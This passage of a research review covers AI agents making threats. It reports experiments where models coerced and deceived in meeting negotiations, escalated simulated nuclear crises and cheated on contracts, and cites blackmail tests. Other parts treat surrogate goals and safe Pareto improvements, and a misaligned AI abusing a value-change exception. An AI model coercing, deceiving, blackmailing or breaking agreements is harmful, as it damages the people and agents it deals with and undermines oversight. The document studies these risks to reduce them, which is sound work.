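Every negotiation that ended without a meeting was a bargaining failure, since a time that suited both sides was available. The 44.7% is an upper bound because the researchers mistakenly stopped the coercion runs after 8 messages instead of 12, and every failure was a run that hit this limit. They had also forbidden the coercing assistant to accept any time other than the one it was pushing for, so the coercion results aren't directly comparable with those for persuasion and deception.

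The coercer's average score rose by only 0.03, but if we score the target on the same scale, its average fell from about 0.5 to almost 0. The target gets 0 both when the coercer gets its preferred time and when there is no meeting.

How well coercion worked depended on the target. Google's Gemma 4 31B gave up the contested time in 79% of coercion runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini in 73%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 13%, and 83% of its runs ended without a meeting. Since normal negotiation is worth about 0.5, coercion does better only if the target gives in roughly half the time or more. A selfish assistant that knew these figures would coerce Gemma and negotiate normally with Claude. But the coercer in the experiment was instructed to coerce and could not be deterred, so Claude's refusals mostly left both sides with nothing.

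The 53.5% measures the effect of an instruction to coerce rather than the success rate of threats, and the threats themselves may not have won the meetings. The coercing assistant also refused to compromise, and an assistant told only to persuade and hold its ground got its way 36.3% of the time with no means of punishing anyone. When Smith and colleagues analysed only the coercion runs that contained an actual threat and no false claims, the average score was about 0.06 lower than in normal negotiation, a difference that was not statistically significant. This comparison might understate the effect of threats, because an assistant may threaten mainly when the target is already refusing.

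Deception worked better, probably because a target that believes a lie sees no reason to resist. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up the contested time in 53% of the deception runs. An agent that resists open pressure can still be easy to fool, so a developer can't infer one kind of robustness from the other.

Smith and colleagues also had agents seek approval from automated reviewers, where coercion had a smaller and less consistent effect than persuasion or deception. When told to coerce, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 threatened the reviewer nearly every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 made threats in under 1% of its runs across the whole study and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 0.2%. Because the Claude models so rarely made threats, a weak result for either one doesn't show that it would be bad at coercion if it tried. The models that did threaten were following instructions, so the study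 can't show how often any of them would choose to threaten on its own.

### Nuclear crises and blackmail in simulation

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models bluffed, built reputations and exploited them without being told to.

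No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. These actions ranged from nuclear alerts to actual strikes, so the figure doesn't show how often threats alone succeeded.

The results bear on whether credible threats deter. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, yet they reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and the game ended by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but never went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. These are single games, but they suggest that credibility can speed up a conflict or prevent one, depending on what each side expects the other to do.

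Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the storylines. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have made it look far more restrained than it was in the games with deadlines.

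The rules may explain part of the aggression. The side that escalated further in a turn generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. The prompts also described one of the leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. A model that treated the exercise as a game may have been playing well when it refused to concede. The simulation shows that language models can use threats strategically over many turns, and that the framing of a situation can change their behaviour sharply. It is weak evidence about how an agent would behave in ordinary tasks, such as buying timber or booking a meeting.

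Blackmail tests have a similar limitation. Smith and colleagues cite work by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which leading models resorted to blackmail in hypothetical settings. Such a test can show that a model is able to blackmail and will do so in some situations. To estimate how often deployed agents would blackmail, researchers would also need to know how often agents encounter such situations and whether they behave differently when they suspect a test.

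### Dispositions to measure

The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to know which properties would make an AI system more likely to start or escalate a catastrophic conflict. Its main concern is that advanced AI systems in conflict might deliberately create suffering on an enormous scale. Taylor, in *Measurement Research Agenda*, proposes to measure several dispositions:

- a tendency to make large threats when in conflict with other agents
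- a tendency to escalate conflicts
- punitiveness, a tendency to impose disproportionately large punishments on wrongdoers
- spite, a preference for frustrating what other agents want
- vengefulness, which is spite towards agents that the system believes have wronged it
- risk tolerance, an indifference to how widely the resources it ends up with might vary, or even a liking for such variation

Risk tolerance is on the list because conflict usually makes outcomes more variable. An agent that doesn't mind that variability has one less reason to avoid conflict.

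Punitiveness may be especially hard to measure, because a useful agent sometimes has to punish to enforce a norm or deter an attack. Taylor asks whether training a model to resist exploitation also makes it more punitive. The scheduling test doesn't show whether it does, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted exploitation there but had no tools for retaliating. Taylor also asks whether developers can improve cooperative skills separately from those that help an agent escalate.

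Researchers also can't realistically stage a conflict between powerful AI systems to see whether their measurements predict what happens. Taylor suggests checking whether a measurement predicts behaviour across many ordinary settings, whether different measurements of the same disposition agree, and whether small changes in wording alter the result. Such checks might catch problems like GPT-5.2's shift under deadlines.

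The agenda also describes experiments by Maxime Riché, who trains a model to act spitefully in simple games based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and then tests whether it is spiteful in other settings. If it is, developers would need to look for spite even in models they never trained to negotiate or make threats.

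## Ways to reduce the harm from threats

Dafoe and colleagues suggest several skills and tools that may help cooperation more than coercion. Other researchers assume that AI agents will threaten each other anyway, and look for ways to reduce the damage when agents carry out their threats.

### Skills that may favour cooperation

Among other things, Dafoe and colleagues suggest *cheap talk*, messages that bind nobody and that an agent can send without giving anything up. An agent can ignore such messages if listening tends to leave it worse off. But it has to notice that this is happening, and in the scheduling experiment lies often worked even on a target that resisted open pressure. Ignoring messages also doesn't protect Bob once Alice has committed to harming him if he refuses.

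They also suggest tools that make honest messages easier to believe, such as trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify what an agent has observed. These tools help an honest agent more than a liar, but can make a genuine threat as believable as a genuine promise.

They suggest that commitments made by contract may favour cooperation because every party has to consent. Alice can commit to harming Bob without his consent, but he has no reason to sign a contract that only makes him worse off. He might still sign one to avoid something worse, as the mill might agree to the discount to keep the buyer out of the log auction. Consent therefore protects an agent only if others can't make threatening commitments outside the contract.

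### Contracts that AI agents negotiate

Several experiments in 2026 tested how well language models cooperate through contracts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar games, with instructions to maximise their own points. The models averaged 7% on a scale where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

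The researchers then let the models propose contracts that set payments between players based on what each one does. The models voted on the proposals and decided whether to accept the winning one. With contracts, their average rose to 80%. It was about 70% when they could instead hand their decisions to a mediator with a publicly known plan, and 59% when the same players met repeatedly. Reputation helped least, with an average of 32% at best.

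Consent seems to matter for promises as well as threats. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that players still fail to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma when each can commit to payments without the other's consent.

Contracts can also help the weaker side. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models in a board game in which players often need each other's coloured chips to reach a goal. Without contracts, the models could promise to pay for each other's moves, but on average they failed to keep 32% of these promises. Contracts enforced by a program raised the two players' combined reward from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where only one player could reach the goal alone, the dependent player's reward rose by 68%, while the stronger player's did not change significantly.

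The stronger player could do much better under a different kind of contract, which transferred up to 20 points from a player who finished. It gained a net 7.4 points on average when it made take-it-or-leave-it offers. So an agent can still use its bargaining power when the other side has to consent. But if the agent walks away, the other side is no worse off than it would have been without a contract, whereas carrying out a threat makes it worse off.

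Contracts also need enforcement. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026), models negotiated and then carried out an unenforced catering contract. Depending on the setup, they cheated cooperative partners in 16–90% of runs, and they kept cheating when the contract became easier to fulfil. Telling the models not to cheat, or giving them institutional incentives to comply, cut the rate to 2.8–13.1%, but they also earned significantly less.

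These experiments support the view that contracts help AI agents cooperate. None of them compares contracts with threats that one agent commits to alone, so they are not yet evidence that contracts are less useful for coercion.

### Surrogate goals

An agent's owner can also try to make threats less harmful by giving the agent a surrogate goal, an added goal that draws threats towards something the owner does not mind losing. Tobias Baumann described the idea in 2017.

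In the original threat game, Alice pays 10 to inflict a loss of 60 if Bob refuses her demand. Suppose Bob's owner makes him care as much about Alice burning 10 of her own money as about that loss. Alice can now threaten to burn 10 instead, and Bob will concede just as often. If he concedes half the time, the results for Alice and Bob's owner are as follows.

| | Alice threatens harm (Alice, owner) | Alice threatens to burn 10 (Alice, owner) |
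|---|---|---|
| Bob concedes | 40, −40 | 40, −40 |
| Bob refuses | −10, −60 | −10, 0 |
| Average | 15, −50 | 15, −20 |

Alice expects the same gain as before, but the owner's expected loss falls from 50 to 20. The owner still loses 40 whenever Bob concedes, so a surrogate goal removes only the harm from failed threats.

If p is the chance that Bob concedes, the owner's expected loss falls from 60 − 20p to 40p, so the owner benefits unless Bob always concedes. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the owner doesn't have to estimate how likely Alice is to make a threat. The owner would need that estimate to decide how much to pay Alice not to make one.

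Surrogate goals only work if they are credible. If Alice thinks Bob has a 40% chance of conceding to the burning threat, she expects to gain 10 from it. She would then go back to threatening harm, which earns her 15. The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda suggests compensating her by making the surrogate threat cheaper to carry out. If Bob treated a threat to burn 1 as seriously as the original threat, Alice would expect to gain 15.4 from it even at a 40% chance of him conceding.

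Alice also needs a reason to switch to threatening the surrogate goal, because she is indifferent if Bob responds to both threats in exactly the same way. Bob's owner could give her one by making him slightly less likely to give in to the original threat. But if Alice ignored the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence, Bob would then refuse more often when refusing could lead to real harm.

A policy of never giving in could protect the owner better, but only if Alice learns of it before she commits. She would lose an expected gain of 15 under this policy, so she has a reason to commit first or avoid finding out about it, and the owner loses 60 from each threat she then makes. On average, never giving in is better for the owner than the surrogate goal only if it deters more than two thirds of the threats. Alice has no reason to resist a surrogate goal, because she does just as well as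 before.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to make language models respond to threats of burning money as they would to ordinary threats. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount of money as the rumours would cost. The researchers compared four methods:

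- *Prompting* explains the surrogate goal to the model and gives examples of how to recognise a surrogate threat.
- *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on surrogate threats paired with suitable responses, such as its own responses to the matching ordinary threats.
- *Three-step scaffolding* uses code to call the model up to three times. The model checks for a surrogate threat, rewrites any it finds as an ordinary threat, and then responds to the rewritten version. The last call doesn't mention surrogate goals, so the model can't reason that burning money would hurt nobody.
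- *Scaffolding with fine-tuned translation* also trains the model to do the rewriting.

The researchers measured the error by taking the difference between a model's chance of giving in to the surrogate threat and its original chance of giving in to the ordinary one. They squared this difference and averaged it over the scenarios. An error of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning had the lowest error, three-step scaffolding had a slightly higher one, and simple prompting had a much higher one. Fine-tuning and scaffolding also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged.

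A surrogate goal could have side effects, such as an agent wasting effort to keep money from burning when nobody is making a threat. The researchers tested this with 1,216 other scenarios, some of them about accidental fires. Three-step scaffolding changed the models' choices by at most 1–5%, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. Simple prompting changed them by just over 5% if the models reasoned in writing first and by more than 10% if they didn't. Simple prompting also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, mostly because it refused more questions.

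These results may not carry over to current models. The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, with fine-tuning done on GPT-3.5 in April 2024. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that scaffolding produced usable responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. A newer model might follow a simple prompt well enough to make the other methods unnecessary.

In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. A model that treats all threats alike would pass the main test without having a surrogate goal, so the researchers wrote prompts to make the responses more varied and sensible.

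The threats were fixed in advance, so no threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal. The experiment shows that a model can respond consistently to the two kinds of threat, but not that Alice would switch from one to the other.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a concept Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. An SPI is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies.

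To state this formally, let p be the combination of programs that the agents would originally use, and let P be the set of such combinations under consideration. A transformation f replaces p with a new combination f(p). If uᵢ is agent i's payoff, f is an SPI on P when

uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every agent i and every p in P.

The improvement is "safe" because it holds for every p in P. The agents don't have to know which programs they would have used, or agree on what split is fair.

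Agents can also use *renegotiation programs*, which keep their original demands but try to limit the damage if bargaining fails. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs bargaining over which values to build into a successor. Call them Alice and Bob. Alice's original program demands 50% of the influence over those values. Bob's demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if she refuses. Their renegotiation programs work as follows:

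1. Each program checks whether the other is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, the agent follows its original program.
2. If it is, Alice still demands 50% and Bob still demands 80%.
3. These demands are incompatible. Under the original programs, Bob would now trigger the device.
4. Instead, each program proposes an outcome that both agents prefer to this. If the proposals match, the agents carry it out. Here, both propose that each AI attempt to take over without using a doomsday device.

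The two sides still fight, but less destructively. They could go further and agree to honour the result of a simulated war. The agenda cites single combat as a historical precedent that probably differs in important ways.

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved a stronger result in 2024, which the agenda summarises. Under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to use the same SPI, and none ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. For example, if Alice and Bob each demand 60 out of 100, either would get 40 by conceding, so the SPI guarantees each at least 40, even if a fight would have left both with nothing. Such an outcome is always available when two agents are dividing a fixed sum, because if their demands add up to more than the sum, the amounts they would get by conceding add up to less than it.

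The proof assumes that agents choose their commitments independently. According to the agenda, unpublished work suggests that the core argument doesn't need this assumption, but the researchers still have to check. The proof also assumes that agents can verify exactly what another agent's program would have done in other circumstances.

A further assumption is that agents don't expect others to punish them for being willing to use SPIs. The argument for this is that Alice can offer Bob a fallback on the condition that he doesn't bargain harder against agents that use SPIs, so he would lose the fallback if he did. But Bob might base his demand on something cruder, such as whether Alice uses SPIs at all. According to the agenda, one of the paper's algorithms also needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation.

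### Would agents agree to use them?

Agents may demand more when conflict becomes less harmful to them. Suppose Bob knows that Alice would accept an even split of 100, and thinks there is a 50% chance that she would accept as little as 20. If both get nothing when bargaining fails, demanding 80 gives Bob an expected 40, so he asks for 50. Now suppose that when bargaining fails, each instead gets what they would have received by accepting the other's demand. If Bob demands 80, he gets 80 if Alice gives in and 50 if she insists on half, an average of 65. He therefore demands 80, and Alice gets 20 either way, rather than the 50 she would have received without this fallback.

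Alice can avoid this by offering the fallback only if Bob demands what he would have demanded had she refused to take part. The agenda calls this condition *participation independence*. In the example, Bob would lose the fallback if he raised his demand, so he would go back to asking for 50.

Some researchers think this condition is too weak. Bob might demand 60 whether or not Alice takes part, but only because, when he chose his demand, he expected her to take part. If he had known she wouldn't, he would have demanded 50. A stricter condition, *foreknowledge independence*, rules this out. Whether agents need it is still an open question.

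Alice and Bob may also disagree about which SPI to use, since different ones can favour different sides, and this would replace the old bargaining problem with a new one. To address this, each agent can accept a set of outcomes, provided that none gives the other agent more than that agent would get by conceding. This makes it easier to find an outcome that both accept, without rewarding either for refusing to compromise. The agenda describes this as a partial solution. In the example with two demands of 60, the agents can each be sure of 40, but may still waste the remaining 20.

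Oesterheld has raised a different problem, which is that an SPI may improve on the agents' default strategies without being better than every other strategy they could choose. For instance, a surrogate goal is better for Bob's owner than the original threat game, but that doesn't explain why the owner should prefer it to never giving in. One possible answer, pursued in the 2024 paper, is to look for SPIs that improve on any original strategy.

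The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AI systems will probably adopt SPIs without anyone's help, but worries that earlier decisions could make this impossible. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. That seems sensible in this scenario, but developers would have to word it carefully so that a misaligned AI couldn't use it to justify changing its values in other ways.

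The timing of a surrogate goal may matter too. An agent that already has one cares about the threats that its demands might provoke, so it has a reason not to demand too much. If its owner sets the demands first and adds the surrogate goal later, the owner can demand more, because the threats will no longer hurt them. Other agents may then refuse to accept the surrogate goal. An agent might therefore need to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments.

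### Research plans

The agenda proposes tests for whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs, fail to suggest an SPI when one would clearly help, or reason badly about SPIs. The researchers plan to share the results with safety teams at AI companies and to explain to developers how to keep SPIs available with little effort. They recognise that this could backfire, for instance by delaying commitments that would have supported SPIs.

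They also want AI assistants to do some of the theoretical work, although they found the models of early 2026 mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs. They are developing a benchmark to track which research tasks models can do reliably. They will keep it private by default, because training on it might also improve reasoning that people could use to cause harm.

The aims for 2027 are much the same. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans*, wants AI systems to be able to use SPIs and wants the agents they bargain with to be willing to participate. He expects future AI systems to be better placed than people to implement SPIs, partly because they can make stronger commitments. The main task for now is therefore to avoid early mistakes, which he thinks are more likely if AI companies pay little attention to SPIs.

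The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks* applies similar caution to the whole field. It recommends developing technologies that improve safety as early as possible and perhaps delaying those that add risk, just as seat belts would ideally have come before fast cars. Because researchers often can't undo the effects of publishing, it advises them to consider the risks whenever they choose a project or decide what to publish, and to consult colleagues who focus on safety. But it says it isn't yet clear which cooperative skills should come first, just as it might have been hard to see why seat belts mattered before the first car accidents.
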